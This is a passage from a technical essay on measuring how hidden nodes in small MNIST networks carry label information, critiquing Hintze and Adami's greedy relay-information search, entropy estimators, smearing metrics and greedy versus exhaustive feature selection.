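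Subtracting the shuffled estimate can overcorrect for a trained classifier. Panzeri and Treves point out that shuffling allows every stimulus to occur with every response, including pairs that never occur in reality. Training pushes numerals towards separate patterns, so the true bias may be near zero even when the shuffled data show a substantial one. It is safer to use the shuffled value as a warning level, because a node may carry no information if removing it loses less than that amount.

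Repeating the estimate on smaller samples avoids this difficulty. *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction for Extracting Useful Representations of Large Empirical Multimodal Datasets* (2024) recommends varying the size of the subset and checking that the estimate stays stable as the subset approaches the full data. Since the leading error is proportional to 1/N, halving the number of images doubles it. Subtracting the half-sample estimate from twice the full-sample estimate therefore cancels the leading error, provided the sample is large enough for that error to dominate the others.

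The plug-in estimate tends to be too high, but held-out data can give one that tends to be too low. One half of the images provides a table of label probabilities for each hidden pattern, and the table is used to predict the labels of the other half. Patterns absent from the first half need a fallback, such as the overall label frequencies. If q(x|y) is the probability the table gives the correct label, the average of −log₂ q(x|y) over the second half can't be below H(X|Y) except by chance. Subtracting this average from H(X) gives the low estimate. Repeating the plug-in calculation on MNIST's 10,000 test images would be less helpful, because the smaller sample makes the leading term of the bias six times as large.

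To test whether the node order is stable, one can draw a bootstrap sample of 60,000 images at random with replacement, rerun the search, and record each node's position. Hintze and Adami report that one analysis of all ten numerals takes about 30 seconds, so 200 repeats would take under two hours. If two nodes swap places in 40% of the repeats, their order means very little. But stable positions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct images and has the same bias as the original sample, or a worse one.

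Bias-corrected estimators try to remove the error itself. The oldest, Miller–Madow, adds the leading term back to each entropy, using the number of states that occurred. The correction changes the difference between two entropies only if their numbers of states differ, so one can test a close ranking of two hidden nodes by comparing the gap between their losses with the difference between their corrections. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) uses such a test in checking whether the entropy of a language model's five sampled answers fell at every reasoning step. The smallest violation was 0.12 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), more than the 0.1 nats by which one extra distinct answer shifts the correction.

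Miller–Madow undercorrects when some states haven't appeared in the sample. La Torre and colleagues compared 18 estimators on randomly generated distributions and found that Chao–Shen and Chao–Wang–Jost, which both account for unseen states, converged fastest for entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information. With 256 possible states and 256 samples, the mean squared error for mutual information was 0.124 for the plug-in estimate and 0.007 for Chao–Wang–Jost. These results make the two estimators worth trying on a trained hidden layer, but they may not perform as well there because its distribution is not much like a random one.

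A classifier's labels take few values, each with many examples, even if there are many hidden patterns with few examples each. General-purpose estimators don't exploit this. *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (Hernández and Samengo, 2019) presents an estimator designed for this situation. It measures how much the label varies within each pattern that occurs at least twice. The number of samples must be at least on the order of the square root of the effective number of patterns. That would be only about 1,000 images even if all 2²⁰ patterns were equally likely.

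Such methods rely on prior assumptions about the distribution. *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* (2021) warns that these assumptions can mislead when data are very scarce, even though bias and variance both look small. If two reasonable estimators give different node orders, the data probably don't determine the order.

### Estimating without bins

Neural estimators avoid rounding. They train a separate network, called a critic, to distinguish true pairs of values from randomly matched ones, and estimate the mutual information from how well it does this. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) argues that this works if the data have an underlying structure with few dimensions, the critic is flexible enough to represent that structure, and there are enough samples to resolve it. The paper's protocol stops training early, checks for bias on subsamples,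 and reports confidence intervals, which few other estimators provide.

Neural estimators could suit activations that form ten clusters, because that structure is simple. They would also avoid the problem that the recorded states don't determine the output. But each of the greedy search's 210 evaluations could require training a new critic, and estimates from different critics could easily differ by more than a loss of 0.01 bits. A neural estimator therefore seems more useful for checking a few sets the search has already found than for running the search.

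## Removing nodes in order of least loss and reading the result

Once there is a way to score a set of nodes, the search itself is short. With relay information as the score, it has five steps:

1. Put all hidden nodes in the relay set, leave the remainder empty, and calculate the relay information.
2. Move one node to the remainder, calculate the relay information for the new relay set given the new remainder, and move the node back. Do this for every node in the relay set.
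3. Permanently remove the node whose trial left the most relay information.
4. Record that node's loss, which is the score before its removal minus the score after it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the relay set is empty.

A search that tracks unconditional information follows the same steps but scores the relay set alone, as I(X;Y_R), and ignores the remainder.

These steps follow the text of Hintze and Adami, not their pseudocode, which seems to contain two mistakes. The pseudocode removes the node with the smallest I_a, where I_a is the information left after a trial removal of node a. A small I_a means a large loss, so this rule would discard the most important nodes first. The text instead keeps the set with the highest information. *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Sardar, Khan and colleagues, 2023) also describes removing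 the node that matters least. The other mistake is a missing prime mark, which makes each trial condition on the old remainder instead of the new one. Both lines are unchanged in the journal version.

### Four nodes by hand

Suppose the label consists of two independent fair bits, A and B, and the output always gets both right. Node Y1 holds A, Y2 holds B, Y3 is a copy of Y1, and Y4 is always 0. Together the nodes hold 2 bits of information about the label.

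The first table follows a search that tracks unconditional information. Each cell gives the number of bits that would be left after removing that node. If nodes tie, the search removes the lowest-numbered one first.

| Round | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Y4 | Removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Y1 | 0 |
| 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | Y4 | 0 |
| 3 | – | 1 | 1 | – | Y2 | 1 |
| 4 | – | – | 0 | – | Y3 | 1 |

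With relay information, the score is 2 bits minus whatever the remainder reveals about the label:

| Round | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Y4 | Removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Y4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | Y1 | 1 |
| 3 | – | 0 | 1 | – | Y3 | 0 |
| 4 | – | 0 | – | – | Y2 | 1 |

After two removals, both searches have Y2 and Y3 left. That pair is enough to read the label. Its unconditional information is the full 2 bits, but its relay information is only 1 bit, because Y1 is now in the remainder and reveals A.

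Which nodes can be removed at the start without loss therefore depends on the measure. With unconditional information, both the idle node and the spare copy can be removed, leaving a smallest set of nodes that holds all the information. Relay information allows only the idle node to be removed without loss, so every node that holds some information on its own remains.

In this example, the printed pseudocode would remove Y2 first because it takes the minimum in the first table, although Y2 is the only node that holds B. Conditioning on the old remainder causes another error. In round 1 the remainder is empty, so removing Y1 appears to leave 2 bits. In round 2 the remainder contains Y1, and the trial removals of Y3 and Y4 both leave 1 bit. If the tie goes to Y4, a program that calculates losses from these trial scores will record a loss of 1 bit for Y4, even though Y4 never changes.

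### Ties

In the first search, the arbitrary choice between the identical nodes Y1 and Y3 decides which of them appears worthless and which ends up in the final pair. This search has eight possible orders, all with losses of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second search has only four possible orders, but its losses depend on how the tie is broken. If the search removes Y2 in round 2 instead of a copy, the losses are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

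Ties can also change the size of the set the search finds. In the ten-node example from Hintze and Adami, three nodes form a relay and two others duplicate its information. Suppose the search tracks unconditional information, each group needs all its members to carry that information, and the search first removes the other five nodes, which are useless. Removing any one of the remaining nodes then loses no information. If the search removes one of the three, the other two in that group become useless as well, and the search ends up with the pair. If it removes one of the pair, it ends up with the group of three, which is not the smallest set. A search that breaks ties at random would find the smaller set three times in five.

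Hintze and Adami suggest branching the search to follow every tied removal. They didn't try this because it would take much longer and because they didn't expect redundant sets to be prominent in many networks. But later in the paper they conclude that many nodes in their own trained network hold redundant information, which makes the case for branching stronger than they acknowledge.

Branching may also take less computation than it seems to, because a program can store the score of each set of nodes and reuse it when a different removal order reaches the same set. Ten interchangeable nodes can be removed in 10! (about 3.6 million) orders, but they form only 1,024 subsets.

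Exact copies still tie when one estimates the information from data, because their columns in the table are the same. Near-copies usually don't tie, so sampling error may determine which is removed first. An easy precaution is to treat losses as tied if they differ by less than the estimation error, choose among the tied nodes at random, and repeat the search many times. The useful result is how often each node remains at a given set size.

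### From losses to importance scores

In the notation of Hintze and Adami, the loss of node n is

ΔI(n) = I_R(Y_R ∪ n) − I_R(Y_R),

where Y_R is the relay set after the removal. They don't use this loss as the node's importance. They use the aggregated relay information, which is the running total of losses up to and including that node's removal:

I_A(n) = Σ ΔI(i), summed over every node i removed so far, including n.

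Their reason is encrypted information. Suppose three nodes jointly hold one bit. Two hold random keys, and the third holds the XOR of both keys and the label. If the search tracks unconditional information, the first removal loses the whole bit and the next two lose nothing. Scoring each node by its own loss would give the first node 1 bit and the other two 0, although all three were equally necessary. The running total gives each node 1 bit.

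This only works with unconditional information. With relay information, the three losses are 0, 0 and 1, and so are the running totals. For three copies of the same bit, the running totals are all 1 with relay information, but 0, 0 and 1 with unconditional information. Each measure therefore gives equivalent nodes equal running totals in only one of the two cases.

The bigger problem is that each node also gets credit for everything the search removed before it. In the four-node example, the scores in bits are:

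| Node | Unconditional: own loss | Unconditional: running total | Relay: own loss | Relay: running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 (bit A) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y2 (bit B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Y3 (copy of Y1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Y4 (constant) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

With unconditional information, Y3 scores 2 bits, although a binary node can hold at most 1, and its identical twin scores 0. The losses add up to the 2 bits that the nodes hold together. The sum of the running totals exceeds this because, with N nodes, it includes the first loss N times, the second N − 1 times, and so on.

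In a larger network the effect can be extreme. Suppose 20 nodes each hold a different fair bit of a 20-bit label. The nodes are equally important, and removing each one loses 1 bit. The running totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, which add up to 210 bits. The last node's score is twenty times the first's only because it was removed last.

The last node's running total always equals the relay information of the whole layer. If no loss is negative, the totals never decrease, so aggregated relay information is best read as a version of the removal order. The loss at each step measures how much information that removal took away.

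### Essentiality

Hintze and Adami also calculate each node's essentiality, the relay information lost when that node alone is removed from the set under study. In their methods section this set is all the hidden nodes, but in their results it is the minimal set that the search found.

The two definitions can give different results when some nodes are copies of others. In the first search above, Y3 has an essentiality of 0 in the full set, because Y1 can replace it. In the minimal set of Y2 and Y3, its essentiality is 1 bit. Y1 isn't in that set, so the second definition assigns it no value. The published maps have a value for all 20 nodes, which fits the full-set definition better.

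Essentiality also depends on the measure. Hintze and Adami write that it is zero for a redundant node, which is true for unconditional information. With relay information, Y1 and Y3 each have an essentiality of 1 bit in the full set, even though they are copies.

Hintze and Adami also mention that a node may become essential only after another node has been removed. Removing one node at a time from the full set can't detect this.

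### Two networks that read numerals

To test the method, Hintze and Adami needed a network in which they already knew what each hidden node did. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, each to tell one numeral from the other nine. Each network had 784 input nodes, two hidden nodes and one output node. They then joined the ten, without further training, into a composite network with 20 hidden nodes and 10 output nodes.

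In the composite, each output node receives input from only two hidden nodes, so 180 of the 200 weights between the hidden and output layers are zero. A good method should therefore find ten pairs of nodes, one for each numeral.

For comparison, they used their ordinary 20-node MNIST network, which they call the full network. It learned all ten numerals together and reached 96% accuracy after 43 passes through the training images. The small networks took considerably longer to reach their target of 98%. If that target counts all images equally, it is less demanding than it sounds, because a detector that always answered "no" would be right about 90% of the time.

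The composite is a useful but imperfect control, because its answer depends on comparing all ten output nodes. A hidden node that feeds only the output for 7 can stop the network from answering "1" by raising that output. So even though the wiring fixes which output each node feeds, a node can still affect the other answers.

### What the maps show

Hintze and Adami ran the search separately for each numeral, using particular relay information. For each network, they drew one map of aggregated relay information and one of essentiality. Each map is a grid with ten rows for the numerals and 20 columns for the nodes, and brighter squares mean higher scores.

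In the composite, both maps show the correct pair of nodes for every numeral, apart from some sampling noise. The essentiality map works here because each module is so small that removing either node causes a large loss, so neither can be a spare copy of the other. This is good evidence that the method finds small, separate modules, though these are also the easiest to find.

The one exception in the composite's maps is node 16, which scores as a relay for numeral 1 but has zero essentiality for that numeral. Hintze and Adami describe it as entirely redundant. If the pairs are in numerical order, node 16 belongs to the detector for the 7s or the 8s, depending on whether the node numbering starts at one or zero. The 1s have their own pair of nodes, so it isn't surprising that the network keeps its information about them when node 16 is removed.

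Node 16's high score in the first map is harder to interpret. If the search tracked unconditional information, then whenever it removed a node at a large loss, removing any of the remaining nodes instead would have lost at least as much. Node 16 therefore probably held information about the 1s that the other nodes still in the set lacked, unless sampling error kept it there. Its score doesn't show how much, because the score is a running total that includes the losses from every node removed earlier. A map of each node's own loss would help.

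The full network's map of aggregated relay information has no clear structure. Hintze and Adami describe the information as distributed haphazardly, and write that any modules one tried to identify would overlap heavily. They had expected this because backpropagation, the usual way of training a network, adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error, and nothing in it encourages a node to deal with only one numeral.

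Many nodes that score highly in this map have low essentiality. Hintze and Adami take this as evidence that the nodes hold redundant information, and conclude that single-node essentiality doesn't show how a network organises its information. Their conclusion seems right, but a high score with low essentiality is weaker evidence of redundancy than they suggest. In the example with 20 independent bits, the last node has a running total of 20 bits and an essentiality of 1 bit, although none of the information is redundant. An essentiality of exactly zero would be better evidence, provided it came from unconditional information.

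Hintze and Adami ran knockouts to check that the networks use the nodes in these maps. They also compared the greedy search with an exhaustive one and found close agreement.

### A number for smearing

Comparing maps by eye is difficult, especially with hundreds of networks. In *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) had already proposed a way to reduce a map to one number. They call a function smeared if it is spread over many nodes, each of which also serves other functions.

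To measure this within one node, take every pair of concepts, note the smaller of the node's two amounts of information, and add up these minima. Their example is a node with 0.2 bits about an object's direction, 0.3 bits about its size and 0.5 bits about its location. The minima are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so the node's smearing is 0.7 bits. A node that carries information about only one concept scores zero, however much it carries. The smearing of a network is the sum over its nodes:

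S = Σ_i Σ_(j>k) min(M_ji, M_ki),

where M_ji is the amount of information that node i has about concept j. Exchanging nodes and concepts in this formula measures how far each concept is spread over different nodes.

Hintze and colleagues compared Markov Brains with two kinds of recurrent neural network. All had ten hidden states and were evolved with a genetic algorithm to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The Markov Brains stored information about the blocks in fewer, more specialised nodes. The recurrent networks smeared it across more nodes and were more vulnerable to sensor noise. Since all three types were evolved, the result suggests that evolution alone isn't enough to prevent smearing.

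### Does dropout spread functions out?

Sardar and colleagues applied the same formula to maps of aggregated relay information to test whether dropout changes how much a network smears its functions, and whether smearing makes a network easier to fool. Dropout, a common technique, switches off randomly chosen nodes during training so that the others can't rely on them too heavily. This could either make nodes more independent or spread every function over more of them.

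Their networks had the same 784, 20 and 10 nodes as the full network above. They trained 100 networks at each dropout rate until every network reached at least 96% accuracy on MNIST, then ran the greedy search for every numeral to fill in a 10 × 20 map. The smearing of one network is a sum of 900 minima, one for each of the 45 pairs of numerals at each of the 20 nodes.

To fool the networks, Sardar and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method. This calculates, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would increase the network's error, and then changes every pixel slightly in the harmful direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the changes ranged from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05. A network's robustness was its average accuracy over these seven levels on all 10,000 test images. (The first level changes nothing, so ordinary accuracy makes up one seventh of the score.)

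Dropout made the networks slightly harder to fool only at low rates, roughly between 0.035 and 0.05, and easier to fool at higher rates. It increased smearing over a wide range of rates. The difference in smearing from networks without dropout had p = 0.001 at a rate of 0.075 and p < 10⁻⁶ at the other rates where it was significant. Less smeared networks were also harder to fool (p < 10⁻¹⁰ for the correlation).

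That p-value alone doesn't show how strong the relationship is, and Sardar and colleagues don't give the correlation coefficient. Another of their results, a correlation of 0.08 with a p-value of 0.003, suggests a sample of roughly 1,400 networks. With that many, a correlation of only −0.17 would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. Smearing would then account for only 3% of the variation in robustness, though the true figure could be larger.

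The design is also correlational. Sardar and colleagues pooled the networks from all dropout rates, and over much of the range dropout increased smearing and reduced robustness, so the two would be correlated even if smearing had no effect on fooling. Comparing the 100 networks trained at the same dropout rate would avoid this problem. A training method that changes only smearing would be better still, but Sardar and colleagues write that they don't know of a form of backpropagation that does this.

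In a second analysis, Sardar and colleagues calculated how sharply the network's error curves as each weight changes, separately for each numeral, and then checked whether the same weights mattered for different numerals. Dropout made the weights more specialised, but networks with more specialised weights were easier to fool, with a correlation of 0.42 between shared weights and robustness. Specialisation therefore appears to go with robustness when measured by the information in nodes, but with vulnerability when measured by weights.

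Sardar and colleagues argue that these are different properties, because an output can depend on many weights without revealing which nodes form a module. The very weak correlation of 0.08 between the two measures supports this. They also say that functional modularity predicts robustness better than the weight measure does. Their published figures don't establish this, because they include no coefficient for smearing to compare with 0.42.

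Measuring smearing from running totals also adds some uncertainty. If no loss is negative, a node's running total is at least as large as its own loss, so a map of running totals cannot show less smearing than a map of losses. Dropout might therefore have increased the measured smearing partly by changing when nodes left the set. Recalculating smearing from the losses would be a simple way to check this.

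All of these results come from one dataset and networks with one hidden layer. Sardar and colleagues varied the layer's width from 10 to 30 nodes and found that accuracy improved little beyond 20 nodes and that robustness was highest at 18. They also found that smearing fell as networks got wider, but warn that the measure depends on the size of the map, so it may not be comparable across widths. The safest conclusion is that dropout does not separate the functions of a small MNIST network, and that the link between smearing and fooling should be tested properly.

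### Training networks to have modules

More recent work has found training methods that do produce modules, including dropout. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output was a different function of just one input. A network can solve this task with four separate channels, or it can mix the inputs and separate them again later. Ordinary training tends to find solutions that mix the inputs.

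Adding noise to the hidden nodes during training separated the connections into four groups when the noise's variance was proportional to a node's activation or to its square. With noise of constant size, the connections stayed mixed. The likely reason is that mixing depends on unwanted contributions cancelling exactly, and noise disrupts this cancellation, which a network with separate channels does not need.

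Dropout is this type of noise. Switching off a node with activation h changes its value by h, so the disturbance is larger for more active nodes. When Qian and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.05, the connections did become modular.

Differences between the experiments could explain why this looks like the opposite of what Sardar and colleagues found. The four-function task consists of independent parts, whereas all ten numerals depend on the same pixels, so an MNIST network may have no natural modules. Qian and colleagues also used leaky ReLU hidden nodes, whose activation keeps growing with their input. They predicted that modules would be harder to obtain with functions that level off, such as the tanh in the MNIST networks. When they replaced the noise with an equivalent penalty on weights and activations, tanh nodes did produce connections that were less modular. Finally, they measured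 modules in the weights, and Sardar and colleagues had already found that measuring weights and measuring information can give different results.

Stronger noise separated the modules more clearly but increased the network's error, and the amount of training data needed to find the modules grew exponentially with their number. Modular networks were less affected by noise in their hidden nodes than networks trained with an ordinary penalty on large weights. This supports a link between modularity and robustness, although random noise differs from images designed to fool the network.

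A more direct approach is to penalise shared information. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) divided the 40 hidden nodes of a recurrent network into two equal groups and used a second network to estimate the mutual information between them. They trained the main network to remember two independent bits while reducing the estimated mutual information. They then scored how differently the groups correlated with the two outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score over 20 runs was 0.62 with the penalty and 0.07 without it. The network learned the task in every run, with or without the penalty.

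Low mutual information between groups doesn't guarantee a sensible division of labour, because two groups also share very little information if one of them is idle. In half of the runs, the connections failed to form clear modules. In the failed run that Tomoda and colleagues show in detail, one group handled both bits while the other was nearly disconnected and mostly produced noise. A map of relay information for each bit should reveal this, because the idle group's columns would be dark in both rows.

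Their second task, separating two mixed signals, shows why it can be worth looking at activations as well as weights. Without a penalty on large weights, the activations still split into two distinct groups, with a modularity of 0.38, but the connections had a modularity of only 0.01. Someone who searched only the weights would probably have missed the two groups.

Another way to encourage modules is to give nodes positions in space, which they normally lack. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* uses this approach for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards.

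In this 2025 paper, every node has a position in its layer, and each connection carries a penalty that depends on the positions of the nodes it joins. At regular intervals during training, the program swaps each of the nodes with the largest total weights into the position that most reduces the total penalty. The network can then keep its important connections with a smaller penalty, while the penalty still discourages the others.

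## Checking the greedy order against exhaustive search

The greedy search recovered small modules in the composite network, where the modules' nodes were known in advance. Nobody knows the right answer for the full network, so Hintze and Adami scored every possible relay set and compared the results with the sets the greedy search found.

### What the two searches cost

A layer of N nodes has 2^N − 1 non-empty sets, and exhaustive search scores all of them. Greedy search tries N removals, then N − 1, and so on down to 1, for a total of N(N + 1)/2. For 20 nodes, exhaustive search needs 1,048,575 evaluations and greedy search needs 210. On a 3.5 GHz desktop computer, with all 60,000 training images and all ten numerals, exhaustive search took about 24 hours and greedy search about 30 seconds. Each extra node doubles the work of exhaustive search, so at this speed 25 nodes would take a month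 and 30 nodes nearly three years.

Hintze and Adami conjecture that the greedy search could analyse a network of 1,000 nodes within the same 24 hours. It would need 500,500 evaluations, about 2,400 times as many as for 20 nodes. The 20-node search takes 30 seconds, so the larger one would take about 20 hours if each evaluation took the same time. But each evaluation compares the hidden patterns of 60,000 images, and these patterns would be 50 times longer. If evaluation time grows in proportion to pattern length, the analysis would take about six weeks.

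A program can avoid most of this extra work by giving each node a random 64-bit number and storing, for each image, the XOR of the numbers of the nodes in the set that are on. Images with the same pattern have the same stored number, and images with different patterns almost never do. Removing a node takes at most one XOR per image, however wide the layer is. The shortage of data is harder to fix. With 1,000 nodes, nearly every image may have its own pattern, and then the estimated loss is zero for every node the search tries to remove from the full set.

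### How close the greedy sets came

The paper reports the result in two slightly different ways. According to the plot caption, fewer than 0.9% of all subsets have more information than the greedy set. According to the text, fewer than 0.9% of "the correct sets" have equal or more information. The comparison presumably involves sets of the same size, but neither version specifies whether the 0.9% applies to each size separately or to all sizes pooled.

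Pooling the sizes would make the result much weaker for small sets. Only 6,195 sets, or 0.59% of the total, have one to four nodes, so the greedy search could pick the worst possible set at each of these sizes and still stay below 0.9%, provided it did well at the larger sizes. If the limit applies to each size separately, the single-node choice must be correct, because one better node out of 20 would be 5%. But at size ten, as many as 1,662 of the 184,756 sets could be better than the greedy one.

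A place in the top 0.9% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the best of 110 sets of a given size drawn at random will on average rank that high. The greedy search may have done far better, since the published figure is only an upper limit.

The figure leaves open how often the greedy search found the best set and how many bits it missed when it didn't. Hintze and Adami write in their discussion that it found the minimal informative set in almost all cases, but they don't give the number of exact matches. A set can rank 1,000th and be only 0.001 bits short of the best, or rank second and be 0.3 bits short. Anyone who repeats the 24-hour run could report both numbers. With ten numerals, two networks and sizes from 1 to 18, there are 360 comparisons to make. (At size 19 the greedy search tries every set, so it can't miss the best one.)

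Hintze and Adami attribute the misses to noise in the entropy estimates and to redundant sets. Noise can't be the whole explanation. Plug-in estimates are the exact information values for the frequencies in the recorded table, so if both searches score the same table, a miss means the greedy search failed on a valid probability distribution. Noise can change which of two nearly equal nodes is removed first, but that matters only if the choice affects later steps. Close agreement between searches that use the same table also doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

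### What the appendix proves

The paper's appendix contains a proof that greedy removal is not "deceptive". A removal would be deceptive if the search took out the node whose removal lost the least information, even though removing two other nodes together would have lost less.

For three nodes, let ΔI_1, ΔI_2 and ΔI_3 be the losses from removing each node alone, and suppose ΔI_3 is the smallest. The loss from removing nodes 1 and 2 together is

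ΔI_12 = I(X_out;Y_1,Y_2|Y_3) = I(X_out;Y_2|Y_3) + I(X_out;Y_1|Y_2,Y_3).

The last term is ΔI_1, and the term before it can't be negative. So ΔI_12 is at least ΔI_1, which is larger than ΔI_3. The same argument shows that removing a larger group loses at least as much information as removing any one of its members.

This is correct, whether or not the nodes are redundant, but it only restates that a smaller set can't have more information than a larger set that contains it. The proof compares the loss of a pair with the loss of a single node. To show that the search finds the best set of every size, one would have to compare pairs with pairs. After removing node 3, the search has to remove node 1 or node 2 next, so its total loss will be ΔI_13 or ΔI_23. The proof doesn't rule out that ΔI_12 is smaller than both.

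### Three detectors

It is smaller in the following case. Suppose the label has three values, a, b and c, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. There are three nodes. Y_a is on exactly when the label is a, and Y_b and Y_c do the same for b and c. Any two nodes determine the label, because if neither is on, the label must be the third value.

A search that tracks unconditional information therefore starts with a three-way tie. If it removes Y_b or Y_c, it can still end with Y_a, which holds 1 bit. If it removes Y_a, it ends with a node that holds only 0.811 bits.

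Branching would solve this problem because all three removals tie, but a little noise would break the tie, for example if Y_a gave the wrong answer for 1% of images.

| Set | Exact detectors (bits) | Y_a wrong 1% of the time (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Y_b and Y_c | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Y_a and either other node | 1.5 | 1.44 |
| Y_a | 1 | 0.92 |
| Y_b or Y_c | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Removing Y_a now loses no information, and removing either of the other nodes loses 0.06 bits. So the search has to remove Y_a first, even though Y_a is still the best single node.

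Hintze and Adami limit their claim to information that isn't stored redundantly, and Y_a is redundant here in the sense that removing it loses no information. But the search can fail even when removing Y_a loses some information. If Y_b and Y_c also make mistakes, on 0.1% of images each, every removal from the full set loses information, at most 0.023 bits for Y_a and at least 0.035 bits for either of the others. The search still removes Y_a first and ends with the wrong node. Partial overlap between nodes is enough to cause the problem, and such overlap is almost unavoidable in a trained classifier when all the nodes carry information about the same ten numerals.

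### Best sets that don't fit inside one another

Sometimes no order of removal gives the best set of nodes at every size. The earlier example had a key, an encrypted bit and a third node that matches the label four times out of five. The best pair is the key and the encrypted bit, but the best single node is the third one, with 0.28 bits. In a ranking, each smaller set is part of the larger one, so no ranking can give both the best pair and the best single node. The greedy search keeps the best pair and therefore ends with a node that holds 0 bits. Exhaustive search would find both sets, but it couldn't turn them into a single order of importance either.

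The greedy search has similar problems with relay information. Suppose a perfect classifier has a key that is 0 for 60% of images, regardless of the label, and two identical nodes that each hold the label XOR the key. Because the key is biased, each identical node holds 0.03 bits about the label on its own, while the key holds none. So the search removes the key first, and then has to remove one of the identical nodes. The two removed nodes together determine the label, so the node left in the relay set has a relay information of zero. If the search had removed the two identical nodes instead, the key would have had a relay information of 0.97 bits.

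Statisticians have known for decades that the best set of one size need not contain the best set of a smaller size. They met the problem when choosing which measurements to use for classification, such as which medical tests to run. Cover (1974) showed in *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best* that running the worse of two tests twice can be better than running any pair that includes the better test.

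A made-up example shows the same effect. Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease. Test 1 is right 80% of the time for everyone. Test 2 never gives a false alarm but detects only 55% of the ill, so it is wrong for 22.5% of patients. Test 1 is therefore the better single test. But running test 2 twice, with independent results, reduces the error to 10.1%, compared with 14.5% for running each test once and 20% for running test 1 twice. The second run of test 2 helps because it can detect ill patients the first run missed without adding false alarms.

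Cover and Van Campenhout (1977), in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, proved that sets of measurements can be ranked by error rate in any order, provided that adding a measurement to a set never raises its error rate. They concluded that no known step-by-step procedure short of exhaustive search always finds the best set of a given size. Their proof used normally distributed measurements, and Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, extended it to discrete measurements with any fixed number of values each, which covers binary nodes. They also showed that a search that skips even one set of the chosen size can do arbitrarily badly, because for some distribution the skipped set is the best by a wide margin.

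These results are all based on counting errors, whereas the greedy search measures information loss in bits. The examples with the detectors and the encrypted pair show that the problem also occurs with bits.

### When a greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy searches come with a guarantee under a condition called submodularity, or diminishing returns. A node must add at least as much information to a small set as to any larger set that contains the small one. Redundant nodes fit this condition because a copy adds less once the original is present. Encrypted nodes violate it because the encrypted bit adds nothing to an empty set but adds a full bit to a set containing only the key.

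Unconditional information is submodular if the nodes are independent of one another once the label is known. In that case

I(X;Y_S) = H(Y_S) − Σ H(Y_i|X),

where the sum runs over the nodes in the set S. Joint entropy always has diminishing returns, and the sum subtracts a fixed amount for each node. This independence is unlikely to hold exactly in a trained network, because hidden nodes also respond to things like the thickness of the pen, which vary among images of the same numeral.

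Shared disturbances of this kind can be useful. In *Mutual Information, Synergy and Some Curious Phenomena for Simple Channels*, Kontoyiannis and Lucena found that two equally noisy observations of a signal are often more informative when their noise is correlated than when it is independent. Comparing two nodes that share the same noise can cancel some of it, and in the encrypted pair it cancels all of it.

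In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved a guarantee for forward selection, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the node that raises the score most. If the score is submodular, never falls when a node is added and is zero for the empty set, forward selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of the same size. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) gives a version for scores that are only approximately submodular, where the guaranteed fraction is 1 − e^(−γ).

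The submodularity ratio γ is the sum of what the nodes in a group add separately, divided by what they add together, in the worst case over all groups and starting sets. It is 1 for a submodular score. If the nodes are the inputs of an AND gate and the label is its output, the nodes' separate information sums to 0.62 bits, but together they hold 0.81 bits, so γ is 0.77 and the guarantee falls to 54%. For the encrypted pair, γ is 0, so there is no guarantee.

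Ranking nodes by their individual information and taking the top k has a much weaker guarantee. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (2016), which is about choosing variables for regression, gives a guarantee of γ/k. For ten nodes, that is at most 10%. In the worst case, the top ten nodes could all be copies of one another.

Hintze and Adami's search goes backward, so none of these guarantees apply to it. Backward removal can do arbitrarily badly even when the score is submodular, as it is for the three detectors, because their mistakes are independent given the label. If the half of the label's probability that was split between two rarer values is instead split among ten, with one exact detector for each, the search again removes the slightly noisy detector Y_a first. It ends with a node that holds only 0.29 bits, although Y_a holds 0.92. Adding more rare values can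 make the final node's information arbitrarily small. Forward selection correctly picks Y_a as the best single node.

Forward selection has the opposite weakness. Suppose a layer contains the key, the encrypted bit and two weak nodes that each match the label 56% of the time. Neither the key nor the encrypted bit is informative about the label alone, so forward selection takes the two weak nodes first and has 0.02 bits, when the encrypted pair would have given 1 bit. Backward removal discards the weak nodes first and keeps the pair. Since the two searches tend to fail on different networks, running both and keeping the better set at each size is worthwhile. Forward selection adds 210 evaluations for 20 nodes. For very large layers, there are two faster approximations to forward selection. Khanna, Elenberg and colleagues (2017) prove guarantees for both in *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection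 via Weak Submodularity*, and these guarantees also need only approximate submodularity.

### The smallest set that keeps everything

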